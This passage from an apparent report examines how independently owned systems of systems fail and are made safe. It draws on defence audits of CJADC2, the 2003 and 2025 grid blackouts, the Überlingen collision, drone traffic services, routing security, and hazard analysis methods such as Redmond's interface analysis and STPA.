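In February 2024, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced that a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 was ready (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Auditors have been less positive about the wider effort. The title of GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) described the department as still defining it. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the department still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. Officials at several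 commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the common goal. Air Force officials and some of the commands' officials said the coordinating team's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

The auditors also found problems that nobody was responsible for solving. Excessive secrecy, for instance, made it hard to share data, but the officials they interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution. The leaders of CJADC2 said that this and several other critical problems were "beyond their purview". GAO recommended creating a framework, sharing lessons from experiments and dealing with the main obstacles. In July 2026 it still listed all three recommendations as open. In August 2026, GAO reported a similar weakness in the Army, which lacked detailed schedule and cost information for its long-term battlefield network.

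Some efforts have succeeded. Roughly every three months, the Pentagon's AI office connects existing systems in an experiment that uses live data. US Central Command said that, after adopting tools from one experiment, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Another experiment joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether they had the supplies for an operation. Hicks's announcement is compatible with the auditors' criticism because systems can be usefully connected without a plan for the whole.

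However, a tenfold increase in targets is little evidence of safety by itself. If the share of misidentified targets stays the same, ten times as many targets means ten times as many mistakes. Frequent software changes are another difficulty. One Army corps told GAO that it had developed 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment, or about one every five days. A joint test held every three months would cover only a few of the resulting configurations.

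### The difficulties practitioners report

These cases resemble what engineers report from less famous programmes. Dahmann, who helped to introduce the acknowledged type, later drew up a list of seven "pain points" from a survey of practitioners, published in 2014:

- **Authority and funding:** the manager of the whole has little power over the constituents and little money to pay for changes to them.
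- **Leadership:** the manager has to persuade people who do not work for the manager.
- **Constituent systems:** the owners have their own users and priorities, and often built their systems for something else.
- **Capabilities and requirements:** it is hard to turn a goal for the whole into requirements for each constituent.
- **Autonomy, interdependence and emergence:** independent changes interact in ways that are hard to foresee.
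- **Testing, validation and learning:** full tests are rarely practical, so engineers have to learn from partial tests and from use.
- **Principles:** practitioners lack an agreed body of guidance on how to think about systems of systems.

*System-of-Systems Acquisition* (Huynh, Osmundson and Rendon, 2011) gives a longer list based on earlier research at the US Naval Postgraduate School. It overlaps heavily with Dahmann's and explains why the problems with authority, funding and testing reinforce each other.

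Authority is hard to establish from the outset because someone has to show each partner that the benefits of joining outweigh the risks. Partners may lose some control over their own systems, and they may have to share secret or commercially valuable design information, which could lose them an advantage. If an owner withholds that information, the assurer's work becomes harder because, as Huynh and colleagues note, managing the risks of the whole requires detailed knowledge of the risks in each constituent.

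The way programmes are funded turns these disagreements into delays. If the Navy has to pay for a software change that mainly protects Army helicopters, its programme office has little reason to put the change first, because the office will be judged on the Navy's own ships, budget and deadlines. In the Black Hawk case, commanders could order cheap changes immediately, but the weakness in encrypted IFF, which would have cost far more to repair, had persisted through years of exercises.

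Testing has both problems. A joint test needs every constituent, or a realistic substitute, at the same time, so one late system can delay it for everyone. Huynh and colleagues point out that even when the hardware arrives, the specialists who understand it may not be available. Each partner also wants to use the test to learn how its own system will behave. Managers under pressure then have an incentive to test whatever has arrived and simulate the rest, which leaves the least evidence about the connections between different owners' systems.

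### Current defence rules on AI assurance

Defence rules on AI mostly apply to one system or one organisation at a time. The British safety standard for contractors goes furthest in covering connections between systems, because it requires them to record the assumptions that link their systems to neighbouring ones. In the Tornado case, such a record might have revealed the assumption that the cockpit would show a transponder failure, and the ministry could have paid for a better warning. It might also have revealed the assumption that Patriot would not treat an aircraft that did not reply as hostile, but a British contract could not have changed Patriot, which belonged to the US Army.

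JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for AI there. This clarifies whom to ask about a particular system, but it helps less when the danger arises between two organisations, each with its own responsible officer.

American rules have a similar gap. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapon systems before development and again before use. The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, includes a task for analysing the hazards of a system of systems, but a contractor has to perform it only if the contract requires it. An office that buys one constituent has little reason to pay for an analysis of the other constituents.

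*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, sets out an approach more specific to AI. Developers would build an assurance case around the main claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They would document how the system interacts with people and other systems, then monitor it in use and reassess it after major changes. The framework is a proposal and leaves the choice of methods, roles and acceptable risk levels to others.

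Its emphasis on scope would have been useful for Patriot. A claim that the classifier worked during heavy missile attacks would not have covered skies full of friendly aircraft, so someone would have had to justify the new use. But the main claim is still about a single system. The framework calls for reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes to the system. A change to a neighbouring owner's software does not change the AI system itself, so the developer might not reassess it until the next scheduled date unless monitoring or a message from the neighbour revealed the change. Kapusta and colleagues require developers to keep their own stakeholders informed, but do not give developers any power to obtain information from another programme.

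The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out its existing plans. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO audit, which found that 29 of 64 planned efforts on responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for this work by February, and its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. The same office runs the CJADC2 experiments, so the Pentagon has been connecting systems faster than it has been adding staff to oversee their AI.

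### How much the record can prove

Investigators studied the Black Hawk and Patriot cases because people died, and they do not hold similar inquiries into days when the systems worked together. Before the 1994 accident, Provide Comfort's crews had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. Some of the weaknesses already existed during those hours, including the Black Hawks' routine use of the wrong code. An official who took part in the later investigations counted over 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown, but without a similar count for an ordinary day, it is hard to tell which of them caused the accident.

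The record therefore gives no success rate for directed or acknowledged systems of systems, and it cannot show which type is safer. Both would require a list of comparable arrangements, including those that never attracted an inquiry, with some measure of how much each was used and how often it caused harm. The 41,000 sorties of 2003 come closest to such a measure, but they cover one campaign and do not show how often a Patriot battery nearly fired on a friendly aircraft.

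A programme failure is also different from a safety failure. Future Combat Systems was cancelled after running far over its original cost estimate. The full brigade never went into service, so nobody learned whether it would have been safe. Patriot met its main military goal in 2003 but killed three allied airmen. The audits of CJADC2 concern money, plans and progress. If the Pentagon carried out all three recommendations, CJADC2 would probably arrive sooner, but someone would still have to show that its constituent systems could tell friend from foe.

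The two well-documented accidents are enough to support the narrower conclusion that a common commander, written rules and compliant crews do not guarantee that anyone has checked the assumptions built into one owner's system about another's. An assurer who relies on central authority should therefore ask for evidence that someone has used that authority on the particular connection, such as a log of transponder checks made in flight or a schedule that lists every helicopter.

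## The infrastructure record of collaborative and virtual arrangements

Civil infrastructure rarely has a single authority in charge. Electricity companies, airlines and Internet providers mostly cooperate by agreement, and sometimes they share little more than airspace or cables. Some of these arrangements have become much safer, but the improvement often followed a disaster and depended on someone gaining a power that nobody had used before.

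### North America's voluntary grid rules and the blackout of 2003

Hundreds of companies own North America's power stations and lines, and a fault in one company's area can spread to others within seconds. In 1968, after a blackout, the industry set up a council called NERC to write reliability rules. Compliance was voluntary. NERC could tell a company it had broken a rule but could not fine it.

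On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the utility's operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. Their load shifted to other lines, which overloaded. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout hit an area with 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

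The task force's final report blamed the 2003 blackout on operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power in FirstEnergy's area, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network, which operators use to control voltage. FirstEnergy had also broken several of NERC's rules, for example by not warning its neighbours of the emergency. The task force wanted binding standards and a single body to enforce them. It also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversaw, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

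The US Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

North America has not had a cascade on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that the fines worked. The previous comparable blackout in the north-east was in 1965, 38 years before the 2003 one. If the new rules made no difference and such blackouts occur at random about once every 38 years, the chance of seeing none in the 19.5 years since June 2007 is e^(−19.5/38), or about 60%. Smaller cascades have continued, including one in September 2011 that cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico.

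The binding rules also covered only the dangers they specified. After a cold spell shut down Texas power stations in 2011, federal staff recommended, but did not require, that owners protect their equipment against frost. Binding winter standards came after many stations froze again in February 2021, when more than 200 people died in Texas during the storm and the blackouts.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

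Spain's grid has a stronger central authority than North America's had in 2003. Red Eléctrica runs the transmission network and can instruct large power stations, although other companies own those stations and the local networks. National operators cooperate across borders under European law and shared protocols. Rooftop solar panels come closest to the virtual type, because grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

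At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. The panel's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attribute the collapse to a combination of factors, "not a single root cause".

Most of those factors concern voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Long lines do both, and they produce more than they absorb when they carry little current. Reactive power also travels badly over long distances, so operators need equipment that can control it in every region. The collapse developed as follows:

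1. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, in two episodes. The Spanish and French operators followed their joint protocol, reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This stopped the swings, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorbed less reactive power as a result. The voltage rose further.
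3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada shut down to protect itself and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW followed 19 seconds later, and then plants supplying another 928 MW.
4. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected.
5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. Five seconds later, their last link to France had gone.

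Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, calls this a vicious circle. Its strength depended on a Spanish rule that required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If that ratio were 0.2, for illustration, plants that cut their output by 500 MW would also absorb 100 Mvar less reactive power, however high the voltage already was. A plant that controlled voltage would absorb more as the voltage rose.

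### How far each party had met its own rules

Most wind and solar plants were obeying that rule. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Their owners could therefore comply fully while making the voltage less stable. Some owners did break a different rule, on when plants may disconnect. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the system. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page report, explains that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level they had to withstand, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass.

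Conventional power stations had a stricter duty. Their reactive power had to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, and several large generators fell short. But the rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and owners paid nothing for missing the target.

Red Eléctrica kept the voltage within Spain's legal limit until the final seconds, but that limit was too close to the voltage at which plants were allowed to disconnect. Spain let its main network reach 435 kilovolts (kV), and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was zero or 5 kV. Portugal's limit was lower, at 420 kV. Red Eléctrica also switched its reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

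The emergency systems met their requirements too. When the grid's frequency fell, they automatically cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. But engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation, and this collapse began with excess voltage. Bialek points out that cutting off customers pushed the voltage even higher, although the investigation found that blocking the cuts would not have saved the grid.

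An owner can run its own system carefully and still depend on a neighbour. Portugal's wind and solar plants above 1 MW helped to control voltage, and none of the country's generators disconnected before 12:33:18, but Portugal still lost power because its grid was tied to Spain's.

Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020), in *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*, define an emergent failure as one in which the system of systems fails although its constituents do not. The Iberian blackout fits this definition only partly, because some owners had broken their rules. But even if every owner had complied, thousands of megawatts of renewable plants would have been unable to respond to the voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but no rule had guaranteed them. If a developer had built an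 AI controller for a Spanish solar plant in 2024, a safety case showing that it kept exactly to the fixed ratio would have been correct but would not have protected Spain from the blackout.

According to testimony recorded by Spain's Congreso de los Diputados, disconnections of generators and customers increased 4.5 times between 2021 and 2023. Excess voltage disconnected equipment again on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. Individual owners might not have recognised these warnings as a pattern.

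The panel also had trouble getting records. According to pv magazine, local network companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW, and several plant owners said they lacked fault records. Two makers of solar equipment volunteered some data, but because of the missing records, the panel never established why some of the plants disconnected.

### Spain's repairs

The panel recommended having renewable plants control voltage, switching reactors automatically, adopting Europe's narrower voltage range and checking protection settings. It called these recommendations "voluntary in nature". The compulsory measures have come from Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, which changed the rules on voltage control and opened dozens of cases against companies.

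The best measure of progress so far is the capacity of renewable plants approved to follow Red Eléctrica's voltage instructions in real time. Plants could begin doing so on 17 March 2026, after passing technical tests. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 gigawatts (GW) out of a possible 32.5 GW, or 46%. The approved capacity is not necessarily in continuous use. In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has kept the grid stable partly by running more gas-fired stations, which costs more.

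Penalties have been slower, with the CNMC preparing its first proposed fines in December 2026, over 19 months after the blackout. These are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) names the three cases that the CNMC has classed as very serious, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Red Eléctrica denies any wrongdoing.

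The CNMC found the recovery of power "swift and effective", but González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that nobody had ever tested the whole process. Some power stations in the recovery plan were unavailable, so operators had to use others. The expert panel wants realistic restart tests every three years, and joint exercises that include network companies and power station owners.

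### Überlingen and the rule of precedence

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without ground equipment. Each unit tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. If two equipped aircraft get too close, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

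A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advisories, repeated the instruction to descend.

Several safeguards on the ground were missing that night. The controller was covering two workstations alone, maintenance work had disabled a visual warning of conflicts, and the main telephone lines were down. German controllers saw the aircraft converging but could not reach the controller by phone.

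The German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, while other guidance told pilots to follow TCAS. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, required pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller says the opposite. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

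A clear rule giving priority to the controller would not have prevented this collision. The controller had given the DHL crew no conflicting order, so they would still have followed TCAS and descended, and the Russian crew would have obeyed the controller and descended too. TCAS has to take priority because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller may have spoken to only one.

The rule took 16 months to write and required no new equipment. It came after a clear warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS's advice. The sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people. A software change that lets TCAS reverse its advice when one crew does not comply took much longer, and Europe did not require it on all large airliners until December 2015.

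A precedence rule also helps only when instructions conflict. In 2006 a business jet and an airliner collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The business jet's transponder was not transmitting, so TCAS gave neither crew an instruction, and there was no conflict to resolve.

### Federated traffic services for drones

Delivery companies want to fly drones beyond the sight of their pilots, often over the same suburbs as their competitors. Air traffic controllers do not manage these low-level flights. In the United States, the companies use a federated system in which each company uses its own traffic service or hires one, and the services exchange flight plans.

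Each plan describes blocks of airspace and the times when a drone will occupy them. A shared index records which services have plans in an area. Before the index accepts a new plan, the service submitting it has to prove that it holds the latest version of every plan nearby. If two plans of equal priority overlap, the one submitted later has to change, so the companies need not negotiate over each flight. They also test their services against each other with shared software.

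In July 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised two competitors, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas using traffic services. In August 2025, it proposed national rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, including a system for certifying such services. The companies coordinated before any disaster forced them to, probably because they needed the FAA's permission to fly.

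An approval shows that the regulator accepted the method, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the method prevents collisions. By the calculation used for the driverless shuttle's trials, a million shared flights without a collision would only support a rate below about three collisions per million flights. Most of those flights would not test the method, because they would never come near another company's drone. The services also cannot keep a drone apart from an aircraft whose operator does not share a plan, such as a hobbyist's drone or a low-flying helicopter.

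### Internet routing security

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks. Each one announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The original routing design does not check whether a network is entitled to announce a block. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route. One of its suppliers passed the route on, and YouTube became unreachable from much of the world for about two hours.

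The main remedy has two parts, both largely voluntary. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. Each part has little effect without the other. The record protects the holder only if other networks check it, and a network that pays for checking mostly protects other holders' addresses.

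This helps explain the slow uptake. The regional registries that allocate addresses began offering signed records in 2011, but coverage did not pass half of all routes for the older, more common type of address until May 2024. Progress sped up around 2020, when several of the largest carriers started rejecting false routes. Their customers gained some protection without doing anything.

Doug Madory and Job Snijders, specialists in Internet routing, estimated in 2022 that a route which contradicts a signed record spreads only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would. But the check against that record covers only the network at the start of the route, so someone can still send traffic along the wrong path.

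Checking routes against shared records also created a new way for networks to fail. In January 2024, an intruder used a stolen password to publish false records for Orange's Spanish network. Other networks that checked the records rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many Orange customers lost Internet access for several hours. This was a common-cause failure because those networks all relied on the same false records.

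In June 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring the nine largest US broadband providers to write plans for routing security. Even a strict American rule would not cover most of the world's networks.

### Comparing the repairs

| Case | What came first | Main repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid | Blackout affecting 50 million people | Compulsory standards and fines from 2007 | No cascade as large since, which proves little by itself |
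| Iberian grid | Blackout affecting more than 50 million people | New voltage-control rules and legal proceedings | 15 of 32.5 GW of renewable capacity approved by October 2026 |
| Collision avoidance | Collision that killed 71 people | A rule that TCAS prevails over controllers | Removes one conflict if crews obey and transponders work |
| Drone traffic | No disaster | Sharing flight plans to get permission to fly | Competitors share airspace; too little data for a collision rate |
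| Internet routing | Repeated outages and thefts | Voluntary records and checks | Half of routes covered after 13 years; false routes spread much less far |

A disaster came first in three of the five cases. As with the defence cases, that share can't be generalised to all infrastructure. More tellingly, each of the three disasters had a precedent or a warning. The 1965 blackout had already shown how a cascade could spread across the north-east, the Japanese near miss involved the same conflict as Überlingen, and Spain's disconnections had been rising for years.

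Voluntary agreement worked best where a few participants could protect many others, as the large carriers did. It works badly when an owner has to pay for something that mostly benefits its neighbours. The drone companies' agreement is only a partial exception, because a regulator controlled entry to the airspace.

A precedence rule is quick and cheap to introduce, and each owner can keep its own system. It suits a conflict that people can identify in advance, between two instructions that cannot both be right. In the Iberian blackout, the voltage depended on the combined effect of dozens of owners' actions, each permissible or slightly wrong, and there was no such conflict to resolve.

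Both electricity cases eventually needed compulsory powers. Spain's experience suggests that the power to issue rules is not enough. Its regulators also needed to check compliance, penalize violations and notice when a rule had become harmful. The fixed ratio for renewable plants was binding, and widespread compliance with it helped bring down the grid.

### Why civil aviation is so safe

Civil aviation is the best evidence that many owners can run a very safe system together. Thousands of airlines, airports, manufacturers and national agencies take part, and no one commands them all. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

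Independent ownership therefore does not make a system of systems unsafe. But aviation has safeguards that most of the other cases lack. Aircraft, pilots and airlines need official approval before carrying passengers, and a state can withdraw that approval or ban a foreign airline. Controllers can give binding instructions to every airliner in their airspace. ICAO cannot force a country to adopt its standards, but a country that departs from them must tell the others. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and airlines share reports of near misses. Aviation also has relatively few aircraft types, so one correction can reach thousands of aircraft.

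Several of these powers resulted from disasters. The United States created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Congress made TCAS compulsory after a collision over a Los Angeles suburb killed 82 people in 1986.

Aviation's protections are weaker where civil and military aircraft share airspace. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, does not issue climb or descend instructions so close to the ground, because they could cause a crash. Investigators searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The data had been available before the collision,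 but no one with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on them.

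## Finding hazards that arise between systems

Safety engineers usually look for hazards one system at a time. They list the parts, ask how each could fail and work out whether the failure could hurt anyone. An owner can do this thoroughly and still miss a hazard that exists only when its system interacts with another owner's.

### Why separate analyses miss hazards

Suppose a radar reports directions as angles from true north, but another service's missile battery measures them from magnetic north. Where the two differ by 10 degrees, the battery will aim about 3.5 km to one side of a target 20 km away. The hazard comes from a difference between the two systems' specifications, but each owner has only one of them. Each system passes every test in its own specification, so neither owner finds a failure to analyse.

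Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, gives mismatched coordinates as an example of an interoperability hazard, in which the receiver of a message misinterprets what the sender meant. In a chapter of *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* (edited by Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008), Robert Alexander, Ruth Alexander-Bown and Tim Kelly argue that when the whole system is in certain states, normal behaviour by every constituent system may be enough to cause an accident. The Iberian blackout was close to being an example of this.

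Even when a constituent does fail, its owner may be unable to tell whether the failure matters. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly give the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on which weapons are nearby, which procedures are in force and whether the people involved think there is a ceasefire, none of which the aircraft's owner can learn by studying the aircraft.

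According to *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017), gaps in knowledge like these are common when complicated systems interact, and they make hazard analysis less reliable. Rae and Alexander (2011) point out in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* that engineers have no deterministic way to find all the hazards of any system. A new method is therefore worth using if it finds hazards that existing methods miss, even though it cannot prove that its list is complete.

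### Interface hazard analysis

Redmond, an Australian air force officer studying at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reasoned that an accident requires a harmful release of energy, and that connecting systems adds no new source of energy. A destroyer can fire a missile at the wrong target without being in a network, but joining one creates new ways for this to happen, such as a surveillance aircraft sending it the wrong position. Because connecting systems adds hazards but no new accidents, analysts can reuse the accident lists that each owner already has. This reasoning suits weapons and vehicles better than power grids, where people can be harmed when the supply of energy stops.

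Redmond distinguishes five types of hazard that arise between systems:

| Type | How the danger arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | One system passes a failure to another over a planned connection | A sensor labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, and a battery fires |
| Proximity | One system affects another outside any planned connection | A radar's emissions corrupt a nearby system's data |
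| Resource | Systems need more of something than there is, or claim the same part of it | Too many drones share a radio band, and some lose their control signal |
| Reconfiguration | Systems join, leave or change hands | A command centre tries to launch an interceptor that another centre had put into maintenance |
| Interoperability | The receiver misinterprets a correct message | The radar and the battery measure from different norths |

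The technique deals only with the first type. It has six steps:

1. Analysts list the systems and record which pairs could ever connect, including pairs that rarely do.
2. They agree on one name for each message. Otherwise a search might not match one owner's "target location" with another's "location of target".
3. For each system, they take every incoming message and apply a set of guide words, such as "omission", "late" or "subtle incorrect" (wrong in a way that the receiver cannot detect). They record whether each bad input could cause an accident or a bad output.
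4. They apply the same guide words to every outgoing message and record which of these faults the system could produce by itself.
5. A program starts from each possible accident and works backwards through the connections until it reaches a fault that could begin the chain.
6. Analysts give each link a rough probability, such as "occasional" or "remote". They combine these and rank the hazards by likelihood and severity.

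Analysts model each system without referring to the others, which suits independent owners. An owner has to disclose how the messages its system sends can go wrong and how receiving bad messages would affect it, but can keep the internal design secret. When a system changes, analysts update only its model and run the search again.

Redmond tried the technique on the American Ballistic Missile Defense System, using 11 types of system, including Aegis destroyers, Patriot batteries, radars and a command centre. The program found 364 interface hazards. In the most serious, one system labelled a friendly aircraft or rocket as a threat and another shot it down. Redmond then added an imaginary sensor whose only recorded fault was a false report of a missile launch. The program found 18 more hazards, although the models of the original 11 systems had not changed. In one, the false report led the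 command centre to order a launch, and the interceptor's exhaust injured people nearby.

These numbers are evidence that the technique can generate hazards to investigate, but they don't measure how many real hazards it would catch. Redmond simplified the data and inferred much of it from each system's role, and many of the 364 hazards were very similar. Nobody compared the list with hazards engineers had found in the real system.

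The technique also becomes unwieldy when an accident needs several bad inputs at once. With ten inputs and ten guide words, analysts have 100 single faults, 4,500 pairs and 120,000 sets of three to consider. (Redmond gives 9,000 pairs and 720,000 sets of three, which count each combination once for every possible order.) The scheme for combining probabilities also assumes that separate faults are independent. If one jamming device can corrupt two messages, their joint failure is much more likely than the scheme would predict.

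The technique's largest gap is that every chain it traces has to begin with a failure. It could have flagged the missing warning in the Black Hawk shootdown under "omission", but it would not find the mismatch between true and magnetic north. Redmond accepts that the other types of hazard need their own methods.

### Control-based analysis across organisations

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not need a failure as its starting point. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control and ask which commands could be dangerous, including commands from equipment that is working correctly. They proceed in four steps:

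1. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. Arrows pointing down stand for commands and arrows pointing up for feedback. The diagram can include managers and regulators as well as machines.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
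4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, paying particular attention to feedback that is missing, late or contradictory.

Consider a railway that crosses a road just before a junction with traffic lights. The railway company owns the barriers and the city owns the traffic lights. The hazard is that a vehicle is on the tracks when a train arrives. When a train approaches, the railway's controller starts the warning lights and sends a signal to the city's controller, which should then give a green light to vehicles leaving the tracks. The analysts examine that green light:

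| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe result |
|---|---|
| The city's controller does not give it | Vehicles in the queue stay on the tracks |
| It gives a green light to the wrong road | More vehicles turn towards the crossing |
| It gives it too late | The train arrives before the queue has cleared |
| It ends it too soon | The last vehicle stops on the tracks |

The situation in the third row can occur without any fault. Suppose the train arrives 20 seconds after the warning starts and the queue needs 10 seconds of green to clear. The city's controller first lets pedestrians finish crossing, which takes up to 8 seconds. The tracks are therefore clear within 18 seconds, with at least 2 seconds to spare. If the city later extends the pedestrian time to 12 seconds to help slower walkers, clearing the tracks can take 22 seconds. The train can then arrive before the tracks are clear, even though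 the railway still gives its specified 20 seconds' warning and the city's lights still meet their specification.

The diagram shows the missing feedback. The city's controller receives a signal that a train is coming but not when it will arrive, and the railway's controller has no feedback on whether the tracks are clear. No arrow connects the city's traffic department to the railway's engineers, so the engineers never learn about the longer pedestrian time. The two controllers can also give conflicting commands. For instance, a driver can get a green light to leave while the railway's exit barrier comes down in front of the car.

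In October 1995, a train killed seven students at a similar crossing in Fox River Grove, Illinois. Their school bus was waiting at a red light with its rear over the tracks. The owners had linked the crossing to the traffic lights, but the light turned green too late for the bus to clear the tracks. Federal investigators criticised the state's transport department for not recognising this problem, and faulted communication between the department and the railway.

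STPA's main output is a list of safety requirements, each with a controller that would have to meet it. For the crossing, the railway could start its warning earlier, or the city could shorten the pedestrian time when a train approaches. The analysis does not determine which owner should pay. It also gives no probabilities, so analysts need another way to prioritize a long list of unsafe commands.

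The diagram can include only the controllers that analysts know about and the timings that owners are willing to reveal. It also poorly suits virtual systems of systems, where much of the danger comes from peer systems reacting to each other. In the traffic game of Ezaki and colleagues, no agent had authority over another, so a diagram of commands would have contained little.

A command may be safe in one state of the combined system and dangerous in another. The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report*, from a project involving Mälardalen University in Sweden, lists a state-based extension of STPA for systems of systems.

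### Simulating many failures

With both of these methods, people have to reason through what each system would do. Researchers at the University of York instead built simulations in which the consequences unfold by themselves. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, illustrated the approach with a military system of systems, and Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe the full procedure:

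1. Engineers collect a description of the system of systems, the missions it will carry out and the accidents that worry them, such as collisions between aircraft.
2. They represent each constituent as a software agent. They also list deviations, meaning ways in which an agent might depart from its intended behaviour, such as losing its radio.
3. A computer runs the missions many times with different combinations of deviations and records what happens.
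4. A machine-learning program looks for combinations that lead to accidents. It builds a decision tree, which sorts the runs by yes-or-no questions such as "did aircraft 1 lose its radio?" until runs with the same outcome fall together.
5. Engineers read off the resulting rules. One might be that aircraft 1 collides with aircraft 2 when aircraft 1 loses its radio.
6. A tracing tool works backwards through the record of a single run to explain how the accident came about. Engineers then decide whether it could happen in reality and whether to change the design or the operating rules.

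The third step could take far too long, because 20 possible deviations give about a million combinations, which would take two years to run at one minute each. The York researchers therefore skipped any combination with a probability below one in ten million per year, a threshold from the nuclear industry. If each of the 20 deviations had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a year, the computer would run the case with no deviations, the 20 single deviations and the 190 pairs. These 211 runs would take about three and a half hours. The computer would skip all combinations of three or more, which is reasonable only if the deviations are independent.

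The researchers applied the approach to two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry, and reported that it found "some interesting hazards". They called the results promising but wanted to see them repeated in a real industrial or operational development. The case studies are evidence that the method can suggest hazards worth investigating, but much weaker evidence that it finds most of them.

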